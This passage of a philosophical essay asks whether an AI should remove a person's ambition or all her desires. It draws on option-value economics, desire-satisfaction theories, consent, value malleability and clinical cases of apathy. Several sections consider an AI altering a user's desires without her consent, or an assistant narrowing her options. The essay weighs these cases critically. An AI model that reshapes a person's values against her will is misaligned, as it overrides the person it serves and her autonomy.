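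The two measures are sometimes equal. If the AI's credence were 0.5, removing the ambition now would be worth 0, as would waiting without learning. Waiting with learning would be worth 5, so both measures would equal 5. Such cases may be one reason economists took a while to distinguish the measures. Fisher argued in 1997 that they were equivalent, and Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with showing in 2005 that they are not. Usage of the terms still varies. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate commitments. For Ruth, that is 2, which Traeger would call the Dixit-Pindyck value.

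Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax, a notional charge on development that corrects the decision of someone who has ignored learning. An AI that ignored learning would remove the ambition now (worth 4) rather than wait a year and then remove it (worth 2). If its designers subtracted a tax of 4 from the value of removing it now, that option would be worth 0, and the AI would wait. They should not apply this tax to an AI that already expects to learn, because that would count the benefit of learning twice.

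*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) explains that the size of the tax is the expected later loss from having acted irreversibly, counting only the cases in which the planner would have reversed the decision if she could. For Ruth, this is a 0.4 chance of losing 10 in the second year. The figure excludes the suffering that removal might prevent, so if her misery is worse than the example assumes, the benefit of removal is larger but the tax is unchanged.

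The practical importance of this correction varies a good deal. The OECD chapter reports that Bulte and colleagues estimated it for tropical forest in Costa Rica in 2002 and found that it justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a small survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, the compensation people wanted for giving up a year in which to learn more was over three quarters of what they would pay for the improvement. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), Rauchs and Willinger found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position today. Their result is evidence about how people choose, and it does not help settle how large the correction is for a desire.

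### How good the evidence has to be

The example assumes that the AI will discover in one year which account is right. Philosophers and monks have worked on that question for more than two thousand years, so the example should assume something weaker.

As Graham-Tomasi points out, learning affects an irreversible decision only if it could show the decision to be wrong. Suppose a year of observing Ruth will move the AI's credence in the craving account to either 0.55 or 0.65, with equal probability. The AI would favour removal in both cases, so the quasi-option value is zero, and waiting is worth 2 while acting now is worth 4. Now suppose the year will move its credence to either 0.3 or 0.9, again with equal probability. The AI would leave the ambition alone at 0.3, but at 0.9 it would remove it and expect to gain 8. Waiting is then worth 4, the same as removing the ambition now. With these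 figures, a year's delay is worthwhile only if the evidence is likely to be more informative than in this second case.

This makes Carroll and colleagues' doubt about later evidence more pressing. If the AI's uncertainty is mostly about which of Ruth's changing desires to judge by, nothing she does this year will change its credence much. If it waits, it will be about as uncertain next spring, after another bad April.

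But part of the disagreement is about facts. According to the Buddhist texts, success would lead Ruth to further craving. If a chorus accepted her and she was content in the back row for a year, that would be evidence that this account doesn't fit her ambition, whether or not it is true of desires in general. Resenting the soloists within a month would suggest that it does fit. The AI can therefore make a better decision about this desire without settling the worth of all desires. A decision to remove all of Ruth's desires depends on every one of them, and it is harder to think of what could happen in a year that would justify it.

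### Losing the evidence along with the choice

Researchers studying AI systems with uncertain goals have reached conclusions similar to the economists'. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an AI that does not know its true goal but has a fixed probability of learning it at each step. The AI's best policy balances the average reward it expects across the goals it considers possible against its ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be right. The balance depends on the probability of learning. If that probability is zero, the AI has no reason to keep other goals within reach, just as the planner has no reason to delay when she cannot learn anything more.

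*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) proposes more directly that an AI should be willing to carry out plans with large effects, but should pause and get more information about what people want when continuing would destroy option value. The paper analyses learning and the preservation of options separately, partly because existing algorithms for acting under this kind of uncertainty worked only in settings where option value was not at stake. That separation is much less reasonable in Ruth's case than for a robot that might break a vase, whose owner can explain afterwards how much she liked it.

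In the economists' basic model, evidence arrives whatever the planner does. Much of the evidence about Ruth's ambition comes from Ruth, from how she sleeps after an audition, whether she regrets the promotions and what she says about opera in October as well as in April. Removing the ambition would therefore prevent some of this evidence from ever existing. She could not react to another rejection, because she would not have auditioned. Removing all her desires would eliminate nearly all of it. (What an objection from her would prove, or her failure to make one, is a further question.)

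Clearing a forest can also destroy evidence, such as plants that no one has yet screened for medicines. In the basic model this loss makes no difference to the planner, because once the forest is gone she has no decision left that the evidence could improve. The loss matters if someone can undo the change. Suppose the AI could restore Ruth's ambition after a year, perfectly and with no downside. If the evidence would arrive whether or not the AI removed the ambition, the AI should remove it now. It would gain an expected 2 in the first year, then learn the truth and gain another expected 6 by either restoring the ambition or leaving it removed. But if removal stopped the evidence from arriving, the AI would begin the second year with the same credence of 0.6 and no reason to restore the ambition.

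| Value of removing the ambition now | Evidence still arrives | Removal stops the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can restore it | 4 | 4 |
| The AI can restore it at no cost | 8 | 4 |

Waiting is worth 6 in every case, so being able to restore a desire strengthens the case for immediate removal only if the AI could still learn that it should restore it. A removal that the AI could reverse but would never have grounds to reverse is worth the same as a permanent one. Someone who prefers changes that can be undone should therefore ask how anyone would learn that a change needed undoing, as well as whether the technology to undo it exists.

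Intermediate cases are more likely than either extreme. If the evidence has probability *r* of arriving after a removal that the AI can reverse, then removal is worth 4 + 4*r*, which is more than 6 only if *r* is above one half. If Ruth lost only her ambition, *r* might be fairly high, since she could read her diaries, talk to her sister and compare one year with another. If she lost all her desires, the AI would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, such as a study of other people who had given up on opera or a decisive philosophical argument. That evidence would not show how the change had gone for Ruth from her own point of view.

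Kanwal and Tran seem to have something like this in mind when they recommend that an AI unsure of a person's preferences preserve her future options without narrowing her flexibility in evaluating them. Keeping a place open for Ruth on next spring's audition list would preserve an option, but she would also need to remain able to care whether she took it.

Even if the AI waits, Ruth remains an imperfect source of evidence. Kanwal and Tran review research suggesting that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, so the wording of the question affects the answer. In the best-known experiments, people thought better of a medical treatment when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the probabilities were identical. An AI that asked Ruth every Sunday whether she still wanted to sing might strengthen or weaken the ambition it was trying to measure.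 It would learn more from things it did not prompt, such as whether she kept practising.

Ruth may be learning what she likes, too. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who discover what they like by trying things, much as a gambler might discover which slot machines pay. Help improved the results for all four kinds of imperfect learner when the helper allowed for the fact that they were still learning. A helper that assumed they already knew what they liked, and only slipped occasionally, could leave them worse off than no help at all. These were simulated people with very simple tastes, but an AI could easily make the same mistake about Ruth. She has been failing auditions for more than twenty years, but she has no idea what it is like to sing in a chorus six nights a week. An AI that inferred the value of her ambition from those auditions would lack that information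 too.

### When acting is the way to learn

Removing a desire can provide evidence as well as reduce it, though the argument so far has considered only the reduction. Nobody has ever observed Ruth, as an adult, without this ambition. She might feel lighter without it, or she might find that much of her life had depended on it, and removing it might be the surest way to find out.

Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, because the information depends on the act. In independent learning, the information comes from the passage of time or from separate research. They were replying to A. M. Freeman, who, like J. R. Miller and F. Lad, had pointed out that the usual conclusion changes when only development can supply the information. Fisher and Hanemann agree, and say it is clear without algebra that this strengthens the case for some development. Their example is oil off the coast of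 California, where finding out whether there is enough to sell probably requires drilling exploratory wells. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* similarly considers a case in which only an irreversible commitment yields new information, and finds that the usual reason for delay can disappear.

Fisher and Hanemann doubt that such cases are typical. In the decisions that interested them, the uncertainty was mainly about what development would destroy, and research could reduce it without any development. A biologist can study a plant's medicinal properties while the forest is still standing. Ruth's case contains both kinds of uncertainty. Whether she would be happier without the ambition is like the question about oil, and removing the ambition might be the better way to find out. What the ambition is worth to her is like the question about the plants, which waiting seems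 better suited to answering.

They also ask how much development it would take to get the information. Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything, in which case a planner who wants the information should develop as little as possible. The equivalent for Ruth would be to delete one minor part of her ambition, say her wish to sing in *Aida*, and learn from this what her whole life would be like without opera. That is hard to believe, and it is more plausible that a larger removal would teach more.

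*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) builds a model on that assumption. Its planner may receive information by waiting, and the more land she develops, the more likely she is to receive it. Testing value is the amount she gains from being able to learn by developing, beyond what she could gain by waiting for information. It is never negative, because she can always decline to test. Being able to test sometimes leads her to develop more land, but it can also lead her to preserve more. When waiting is expensive and the information may never come, a planner who cannot test will develop everything at once, whereas one who can test may develop only part of the land and decide about the rest later.

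Both effects appear in Ruth's numbers. Suppose the AI can permanently weaken her ambition by any fraction, with proportional gains and losses. Suppose also that removing all of it would raise the AI's chance of learning the truth within the year by 40 percentage points, and that removing part of it would raise that chance proportionally less. If the AI hasn't learned the truth by then, it removes whatever is left.

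| Chance of learning the truth by waiting | Remove everything now | Wait | Best partial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.2, removing five eighths |
| 60% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.6, removing three eighths |

If the chance of learning by waiting is 40 per cent, an AI that could not test would remove Ruth's whole ambition immediately, while one that could test would leave three eighths of it in place for at least a year. If the chance is 60 per cent, an AI that could not test would leave the whole ambition alone, while one that could test would remove three eighths of it. The gain from testing is about 0.2 in both cases, which is small given how much testing changes the decision, and small errors in the AI's figures could easily cancel it.

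An advocate of ending desires could use this to argue for removing part of the ambition now. The argument works only if the ambition can be divided into parts that resemble the whole. Losing five eighths of a wish to sing professionally might leave Ruth with a pleasant hobby, or it might leave her still wanting to audition but no longer wanting it enough to practise. In the second case, the AI would learn little about what life would be like without the ambition.

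The argument is even weaker if the AI must remove either all of Ruth's desires or none, because any test would remove them all. Attanasi and Montesano's central assumption also fails in this case. They assume that a planner who takes more of an irreversible action is more likely to learn, but removing all of Ruth's desires would make the AI less likely to learn how the change had affected her. She could still report the time and the weather, but those reports would not help the AI decide.

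Even for the ambition alone, dependent learning favours a permanent change only if a temporary one could not supply the same information. Fisher and Hanemann would presumably ask whether the AI needed to remove the ambition to get that information. Suppressing it for a month might show Ruth nearly everything that removal would, and she would get it back in time for the spring auditions. But if she knew it was coming back, she might spend the month waiting for it, and the AI would learn how she copes with a pause rather than a permanent loss.

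## The case for letting the person's existing desires decide

An AI may well need Ruth's permission to remove her ambition, whereas a planner deciding about a forest does not need the forest's. On the third position, her existing desires should decide what happens to her ambition, and whether the change is reversible matters much less. A stranger who cuts off Ruth's hair while she sleeps wrongs her even though it will grow back, but a surgeon who sterilises a patient at her request does not wrong her, even if the operation is permanent. By the same reasoning, removing Ruth's ambition against her will would wrong her even if the AI could restore it the next day, while removing it at her request might be permissible even if nobody could ever restore it.

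Anyone who holds this position has to explain why Ruth's current desires should outrank the ones she would have afterwards. Philosophers have mostly studied this question using cases where changing a person's desires would leave that person more satisfied.

### Arneson's pill

Richard Arneson describes such a case in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006). He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to particular friends and family, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would immediately replace all these attachments with a desire for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The pill costs him nothing and would raise his lifetime satisfaction. If the best life for him is the one with the most satisfaction, he should take the pill.

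John Rawls had already objected in 1982 that theories with this consequence turn people into "bare persons", who would give up any attachment or loyalty if new aims promised more satisfaction overall. It is hard to believe that Ruth loves her sister if she would give up the relationship for a slightly more satisfying hobby.

In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) recounts Brian Barry's reply to Rawls. Barry agreed that Rawls's charge holds against theories that want each person to have as many satisfied desires as possible. He thought it more plausible that what is good is satisfying the wants a person actually has. He adapted a slogan from population ethics, which says that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. In Barry's version, we favour making desires satisfied but are neutral about making satisfied desires.

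Preference-affecting views build on this slogan. On these views, Arneson loses something if his desire for a life with Sam goes unsatisfied, and no amount of satisfaction of his new desires can make up for that loss, since he would have those desires only because of the pill. The same goes for his gladness at having taken the pill, which the pill would also have produced. Taking the pill is worse for him if he would rather not take it, but these views give no reason against it if he cares more about being satisfied than about Sam and the bicycle.

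A simple rule against altering people without their consent would also stop anyone from forcing the pill on Arneson. But someone who relied on that rule alone could still think the pill would be good for him. Defenders of preference-affecting views find this combination odd, because it isn't clear whose interests the rule would then serve. On a compromise view, new satisfactions count for something but have to exceed the loss by a wide margin.

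Some people respond that the pill seems bad because it changes Arneson so thoroughly that it replaces him with someone else, so no special theory of desire is needed. This may be right about removing all of Ruth's desires. It is less convincing about removing her ambition, since people fall out of love, or give up what they cared about most, and remain the same people.

### The difficulty of stating the view exactly

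Dietz calls Barry's side of the dispute reactive desire satisfactionism. On this view, a person can benefit only from the satisfaction of desires she already has in some sense. Proactive desire satisfactionism holds that she also benefits from acquiring new desires that are then satisfied. The proactive view explains why it is kind to introduce a friend to a dish he will come to love, and why death is bad for a heartbroken teenager who currently wants nothing from the next fifty years. The reactive view explains why Kate gained nothing from the pill that made her want a red tree. It also fits Connie Rosati's idea that what is good for a person must suit her. Rosati says that when a mad neurosurgeon gives someone new concerns, they do not suit her, because she "has been made to fit them".

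The reactive view is hard to state. Dietz tests it with a case in which a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French epic. According to the reactive view, the hypnosis does her no good. But once she wants the book, getting it seems undeniably good for her. A bystander who foresaw the hypnosis and ordered the book in advance would seem to benefit her too. Dietz looks for a theory that fits all three judgments and finds that each candidate has a serious problem.

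| Proposal | Cost |
|---|---|
| Count frustrated desires as bad but satisfied ones as neutral, as Fehige does | A perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having been born |
| Ignore desires that have the wrong kind of cause | Getting the book never benefits her |
| Judge every possible outcome by the desires she actually has | If the hypnotist does make her want the book, buying it without hypnotising her would have benefited her equally |
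| Ignore future desires | The bystander does not benefit her, and she has no reason to save for things she will want later |
| Ignore desires whose existence depends on what the person judging does | How well her life goes depends on who is judging it, and when |

The last proposal, Dietz's own attempt to rescue the view, comes closest to succeeding. Under this proposal, the hypnotist should ignore the desire he is about to create, while the bystander should count it because he cannot prevent it. But the woman cannot prevent the desire either, so she should regard the hypnosis as a benefit even though the hypnotist should not. Dietz calls this a weird kind of paternalism.

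Dale Dorsey tries to avoid the problem by applying the reactive idea to reasons for action instead of well-being. He accepts that new satisfied desires make a person better off, but denies that this gives her any self-interested reason to acquire them. He adapts another of Arneson's cases, in which an athlete with Olympic ambitions can pursue them with mixed success or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey thinks that settling for shuffleboard would be a terrible tragedy. Dietz replies that if it would be a tragedy, that is surely because the athlete would be worse off, and Dorsey's theory implies that he would not be.

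Dietz makes a concession to people drawn to the reactive view. Even if new satisfactions add to well-being, the athlete may have reason to be true to himself, and other people may have reason to respect his autonomy. These reasons must be weighed against reasons of well-being, which will sometimes be stronger. In Ruth's case, this makes it easier to argue that removal against her will would wrong her than that it would be bad for her. It also means that enough misery could outweigh the wrong.

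### How a desire theory can favour removal

In all these cases, someone acquires new desires. The AI would only delete one, which is a good thing according to some desire theories. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) sets out a theory, known as concurrentism, on which a desire counts only if the person gets what she wants while she still wants it. This answers a problem that led Richard Brandt to give up the desire theory. Suppose a man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week beforehand he comes to prefer easy listening. On a theory that adds up all his desires over time, his friends should play rock and roll even though he no longer wants it, whereas on concurrentism they should play easy listening.

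But if the AI removes Ruth's ambition today, concurrentism implies that her twenty-two years of wanting to sing no longer give anyone a reason to get her into a chorus, just as the wish for rock and roll no longer gives anyone a reason to fulfill it. So on both concurrentism and the adding-up view, removing the ambition improves her life if it would have been mostly frustrated. Heathwood accepts that a desire can be criticized because the person would have had a better balance of satisfaction over frustration without it.

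Heathwood prefers a subjective version, in which what matters is whether a person believes she is getting what she wants. Hopeful anticipation then counts in her favour. Suppose Ruth spends four months of each year confident that a chorus will take her and eight months sure that none will. If the ambition has a strength of 10 and each month counts once, it scores 40 − 80 = −40 a year. The AI could raise this score by removing the ambition or, more easily, by encouraging false hope, which many people would find just as objectionable.

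Heathwood (2024) argues in *From the Perspective of Prudence* that changing one's desires to fit the world is just as prudent as changing the world to fit one's desires. The paper disputes Dorsey's view of another of his cases, in which Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and has only the final tests left. She could instead take a pill that permanently makes her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off but thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. He argues that a desire cannot count in favour of an action if she will have it only because she performs that action.

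Heathwood suspects that irrelevant features of the case produce Dorsey's intuition. People dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has had her ambition for a long time, and being an astronaut sounds grander than being a pilot. So Heathwood gives a case without these features, in which Riesen has to paint his house white or grey. He prefers white, but would come to prefer grey if he thought about it longer, and he will be happy with whichever he chooses. Dorsey's rule implies that it would be a mistake for him to keep thinking, which is absurd.

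In another case, Steven is severely depressed and will live in Fargo, North Dakota, for the rest of his life. He has no preferences about the weather. Either of two drugs would cure him, but one would also make him like the cold and the other the heat. He should obviously take the one that makes him like the cold. Dorsey's rule cannot explain why, because it ignores both new preferences.

These cases are strong evidence against ignoring new desires altogether, but weaker evidence against the claim that new desires cannot outweigh important existing ones. Steven has no existing desire about the weather, and Riesen has only a mild one about paint, whereas Ruth has turned down two promotions for the sake of her existing desire. Heathwood would reply, correctly, that a theory that counts only concurrent satisfaction gives no reason to weight a desire more heavily because of its history. Such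 a theory would therefore need an additional principle if Ruth's history matters.

### What would have to be added

One could add the idea, already awkward for antifrustrationists, that a desire still counts after the person has lost it. On the earlier figures, keeping Ruth's ambition is worth 20*p* − 10, where *p* is her chance of success, and removing it is worth 0 if lost desires stop counting. If her present desire continues to count, removing the ambition is worth −10, because she will stop auditioning and that desire will certainly go unfulfilled. Keeping the ambition is then better than removing it unless she has no chance of success, in which case the two are equal.

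Counting Ruth's existing desires protects her ambition less than it seems to. If she has a 10 per cent chance of achieving it, keeping the ambition is worth −8 and removing it −10, a difference of only 2. Suppose she also has a fairly weak desire, of strength 3, to be free of the misery. Keeping the ambition would frustrate that desire and removing it would satisfy it, so the totals become −11 for keeping the ambition and −7 for removing it. Removal is then the better option, unless she also wants to keep the ambition.

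Judging a change of desire only by the desires a person had beforehand also has odd results. *The Desire Machine*, a paper about a device that makes its users want whatever actually happens, points out that almost any change looks bad by that standard, since a person who stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. It would follow that adults should never have given up their childhood desires. But if later desires set the standard, the best desires are the ones easiest to satisfy, and everyone should enter the machine.

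The paper considers requiring that changes make a person's desires more coherent. This would rule out the machine, but it would protect poorly against removing all her desires, because someone with no desires has a perfectly coherent set of them. The paper's own solution is that satisfying a desire benefits a person more if the desire is fitting, meaning that its object is worth wanting from her point of view. That would protect Ruth's ambition if singing is worth wanting. It would also mean that what is good for her depends partly on something other than her desires, so an AI that followed this view could overrule her.

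Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, rejects the idea that present desires should decide alone. He had long wondered whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values. He recommends that someone in this position choose as a collective would, considering the values of both present and future selves. On this approach, the values of a future Ruth who enjoyed her evenings and her promotion would count in deciding whether the AI removed her ambition. A future Ruth with no desires would have no values to contribute, so the selves who still wanted things would decide.

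The remaining option is to decide by Ruth's existing desires instead of by a theory of well-being. Removal might be good for Ruth and still be wrong if she does not want it, just as it might be wrong to force a healthy diet on her. This option requires an account of when a change in someone's desires is properly her own, but not an exact statement of the reactive view.

### Changes that are a person's own

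*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. It concludes that an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the resulting values are good.

A change in someone's desires is plausibly more legitimate the more she determines it herself. Suppose a man who is bored by jazz suspects he is missing something, goes to concerts for several weeks and gradually comes to love it. A woman comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that worships it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. They end up with the same taste, but he began the process freely and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it at any point, whereas the cult made it very hard for her to do so. Someone whose video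 recommendations gradually turn him into a jazz fan falls somewhere between them.

Direct removal does badly on one part of this test. Ruth could ask for it, but if the AI deletes her ambition in an instant, she cannot change course halfway. A patient under anaesthetic cannot stop her operation either, yet few people think the operation is illegitimate if she agreed to it beforehand. This suggests that a free and informed decision can partly make up for a lack of control during the change. It does not show that such a decision makes up for it entirely, because most operations do not change patients' values.

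Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a puzzle about how anyone can change her own values. If the new values follow from the old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about. If they conflict with the old ones or are unrelated to them, she does not bring about the change herself. Callard's solution is that a person's old values can depend on the new ones she is trying to acquire. This describes the man at the jazz concerts, who is trying to value music he cannot yet appreciate. It fits Ruth only if she wants to lose her ambition for the sake of another way of living whose value she has begun to see. If she only wants the pain to stop, her request follows from values she already has.

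Preventing legitimate change is also a harm. A society that stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change what they care about would deprive them of an important freedom. An AI could do the same by sticking too closely to the desires it has on record. Suppose Ruth's assistant has "become an opera singer" stored as her main goal. It sends her audition notices, declines invitations that clash with singing practice and never mentions the amateur choir near the dental practice. It has not altered any of her desires, but it has made it harder for her to discover that she would be happier singing for fun on Thursdays. Ruth may want the chance to outgrow her existing desires, so letting them decide cannot mean preserving them.

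### Preferences about how preferences change

A person can also have views about these processes. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences, which are much like Frankfurt's second-order desires, from preference-change preferences, which are about how one comes to have a preference. Ruth might want to be rid of her ambition but hate the thought of an AI deleting it, and hope to wear it out with a few more years of auditions. She would then have a meta-preference against the ambition and a preference-change preference against direct removal. An AI that considered only her meta-preference would rid her of the ambition in a way she rejects.

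Franklin and colleagues cite several standards for acceptable methods. A 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act prohibited systems that used subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. Ben Colburn argues that covert influence undermines autonomy because people cannot understand why they have the resulting preferences. Cass Sunstein counts influence as manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Secretly deleting Ruth's ambition would fail all of these standards if it harmed her. Deleting it after she had thought about the decision for six months would do much better, even though the deletion itself gives her nothing to reflect on.

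Franklin and colleagues add in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not override a strongly held first-order preference. A passing wish not to care about opera would therefore be a poor reason to remove a desire that has shaped Ruth's adult life.

### When Ruth asks, refuses or cannot decide

If Ruth asks the AI to remove her ambition to sing, then under the existing-desires position the AI should first find out what she is asking for. If she only wants relief, suppressing the ambition might serve her just as well. She should know that before she decides, and she should know what another year might reveal. The AI would also need to be sure that it had not talked her into asking. If she understands all this and still doesn't want to be someone who longs to sing, the position permits permanent removal. An advocate of caution will object that she is giving up a valuable option. On this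 position, she may give it up because it is hers, just as she may give up options by selling a house or having a child.

If Ruth refuses, the AI must leave her ambition alone, even if it is fairly confident in the craving account and could restore the ambition later. It also may not suppress the ambition for a month without her agreement, although the case for caution alone seems to allow that. It can still tell her that she seems happiest in the weeks when she forgets to practise, since she can consider this and reject it. Defenders of the craving account will say that her refusal is a symptom of the craving, so it shouldn't decide whether the craving is treated. This has some force when a craving has impaired someone's judgement about everything else. But Ruth holds down a job, understands her chances and can describe what the ambition has done to her life, so her refusal looks like her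 own judgement.

Most of the time, however, Ruth neither asks nor refuses, because she wants the ambition gone in a bad April but not in October. Favoring what she wants in October because she is calmer then is already a choice about which of her preferences should win, and she may not agree with it. Franklin and colleagues note that many theories define a person's true preferences as those she would have after calm, informed reflection, but that some people feel their true preferences emerge when their emotions are strongest.

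The AI could ask Ruth to agree on a procedure, such as acting only if she makes the same request in both April and October. If she can't agree on that either, her existing desires don't decide the matter, and the reason for treating reversibility as secondary no longer applies. Suppressing the ambition for a month, if she agrees to it, would then be better than removing it, because it gives the Ruth of April some relief without permanently taking anything from the Ruth of October.

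A request from Ruth to remove all her desires would almost always involve this kind of conflict, even if she never wavered. She would be asking the AI to act on one desire against nearly everything else she wants, including to visit her sister next Sunday. Her existing desires would support total removal only if that one desire outweighed all the others together. This could be true of someone in unbearable and incurable suffering, but Ruth's failed singing career gives no reason to think it is true of her.

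## Whether a person without desires can object, and what their silence shows

Suppose an AI misread something Ruth said during a difficult April and removed all her desires. The argument for caution assumes that nobody would then ask for them back, because Ruth would have lost the standpoint from which to object, and the AI might take her silence to mean that all was well. This assumption is wrong if Ruth could object without desires. It also matters much less if her silence would be good evidence that the removal had not harmed her.

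### What an objection requires

To object to a change, Ruth has to notice it, judge it bad, and have some motive to say so. If the AI removed only her ambition, she could still do all three, but singing would no longer matter to her, so she would have lost her main reason for minding. She could resent what the AI did without missing opera.

If the AI removed all of Ruth's desires, she could still notice the change, since she would remember visiting her sister on Sundays and know that she had stopped. Philosophers disagree about whether she could judge the change to be bad. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges something to be bad has at least a slight motive to avoid it. If they are right, Ruth could say only that she used to think such a change would be bad, or that her sister thinks so now. Externalists hold that a person can make the judgement without having that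 motive, as some severely depressed people seem to when they agree that they ought to get out of bed. In that case, Ruth might sincerely believe that something terrible had happened to her and do nothing about it, but the AI could still discover its mistake by asking her.

### Patients who start nothing

Nobody has ever removed all of a person's desires, but some brain injuries produce a similar condition. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes patients who no longer begin actions or trains of thought by themselves but respond normally when someone prompts them. Left alone, they typically feel that their minds are empty. Other names for the condition include psychic akinesia and athymhormia.

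The usual cause is damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that help turn motives into actions. Doctors have described few patients in detail. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reports on three patients who had recovered from a toxic brain illness. Their damage was mainly in the globus pallidus, through which most of the basal ganglia's output passes. All three had normal intellectual abilities.

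*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes two men with tiny strokes in the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia. One, a retired police officer of sixty-four, never asked for food, even after more than a day without any. He ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites, and he reported no sadness, anxiety or thoughts.

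The other was a professor of sixty who used to start work at three in the morning and had loved gardening and fine food. Now he had to force himself out of bed, and he said he ate only "by principle". He still did some teaching as a routine, and he went to board meetings but never spoke up. During more than seven years of follow-up, he never complained, asked his neurologist a question or began a conversation. He would sit in silence until the neurologist asked him something, and then answer briefly and sensibly. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. His memory was intact, but he did very badly on a card-sorting test that requires people to work out a changing rule.

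Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) report a similar case in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*. KD, a 41-year-old man with a normal IQ, lost his job after his strokes and then did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been a keen music listener, but when he moved flat he left his music system in pieces because he "couldn't be bothered". He knew he had changed and mentioned that his friends now found him boring, but he seemed little concerned and asked his doctors no questions.

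*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, by Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), describes a 26-year-old kitchen assistant whose circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose. He did not complain spontaneously, but he acknowledged that he was ill, and when the doctors questioned him directly, he said his mind was completely empty. He also said he had no feelings but might have some if something exceptionally intense happened. His case is weaker evidence about Ruth because the injury had also damaged his memory and reasoning.

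### Being unable to object and never volunteering an objection

All these men could speak and answered questions, but they had lost the tendency to raise anything themselves. If Ruth were like them, she could tell the AI that something was wrong but would probably never volunteer it. The AI might therefore learn a good deal by asking her instead of waiting for her to complain.

The AI might not hear an objection, though. The patients described their condition accurately, and the professor's account of having no energy, appetite or enthusiasm would sound like a complaint from anyone else. But he never asked his neurologist to do anything about it, so he seems to have known what he had lost without wanting it back.

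An experiment helps explain how this could happen. *Disconnecting force from money* compared thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit to thirteen with Parkinson's disease. In one task, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In the other, various sums of money were at stake, and how much they won depended on how hard they squeezed. The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the others did, and their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, responded to the money in the same way. But they did not squeeze harder when there was more money to win, so they apparently registered its value without acting on it. An externalist might expect Ruth to be in a similar state, although sweating slightly at a larger sum is very different from judging that one's life has gone wrong.

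The result also shows that these patients had not lost everything that might count as a desire. On the action-based theory, they did not want the larger sums more than the smaller ones, but on a feeling-based theory they still had some desire. Removing every desire would go further. Answering a question is an action, so on the action-based theory Ruth would need some desire to answer, if only to be polite or to end the conversation. The patients may have kept desires like these. If Ruth had none, she would not answer the AI, and it could not tell whether she judged the change to be bad or had no view about it.

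Other patients stay silent even though they still want things. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do but lack the drive to begin. If a botched removal left Ruth in this condition, she would want her old life back but lack the drive to ask for it. The AI would probably find out if it asked her, because people with this condition can describe their goals.

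People other than Ruth could also object. The police officer's wife described how much he had changed, and the professor's family and colleagues found the change in him striking. Ruth's sister would probably notice on the first Sunday that Ruth didn't visit. The assumption that nobody would ask for a person's desires back is therefore too strong for anyone with close relatives, although it may be true of people who live alone. Ruth's sister could report that Ruth had changed and that she missed her, but she would know much less about what the change was like for Ruth.

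Defenders of a craving account might ask why anyone should call these patients ill. The professor lost his ambitions, and for seven years he never seemed bored, anxious or depressed. Baars (2002), reviewing Laplane and Dubois's paper, remarked that such patients have "too much peace of mind". Buddhists would probably agree with Baars, since they count indifference as a fault, but an antifrustrationist would find it harder to say what the professor was missing. Doctors and relatives who are sure he was missing something still have desires themselves, and the dispute is about whether having desires is valuable.

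Habib recounts the case of a nineteen-year-old woman with damage to her globus pallidus who lay down under an umbrella on a beach. She stayed there as the shade moved away, and her parents found her hours later with severe sunburn. This case should worry people on both sides, because burnt skin hurts whether or not desires have any authority. If a person in this condition will lie still while the sun burns her, her failure to complain is very poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

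### Being glad afterwards

If the AI removed only Ruth's ambition, she might do more than stay silent. She might accept the next promotion, spend her evenings with friends and say at fifty that she was glad the AI had done it. Many people would think this settled the matter.

Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that expecting to be glad of a choice does not show that we should make it. People often decide what to do by predicting what they will be glad to have done. Someone tempted to go to the cinema may conclude that she should work on her paper tonight because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. This seems sensible. But a fourteen-year-old girl could conclude in the same way that she should have a baby now, because she will love the child and be glad that it exists, and almost everyone would tell her to wait.

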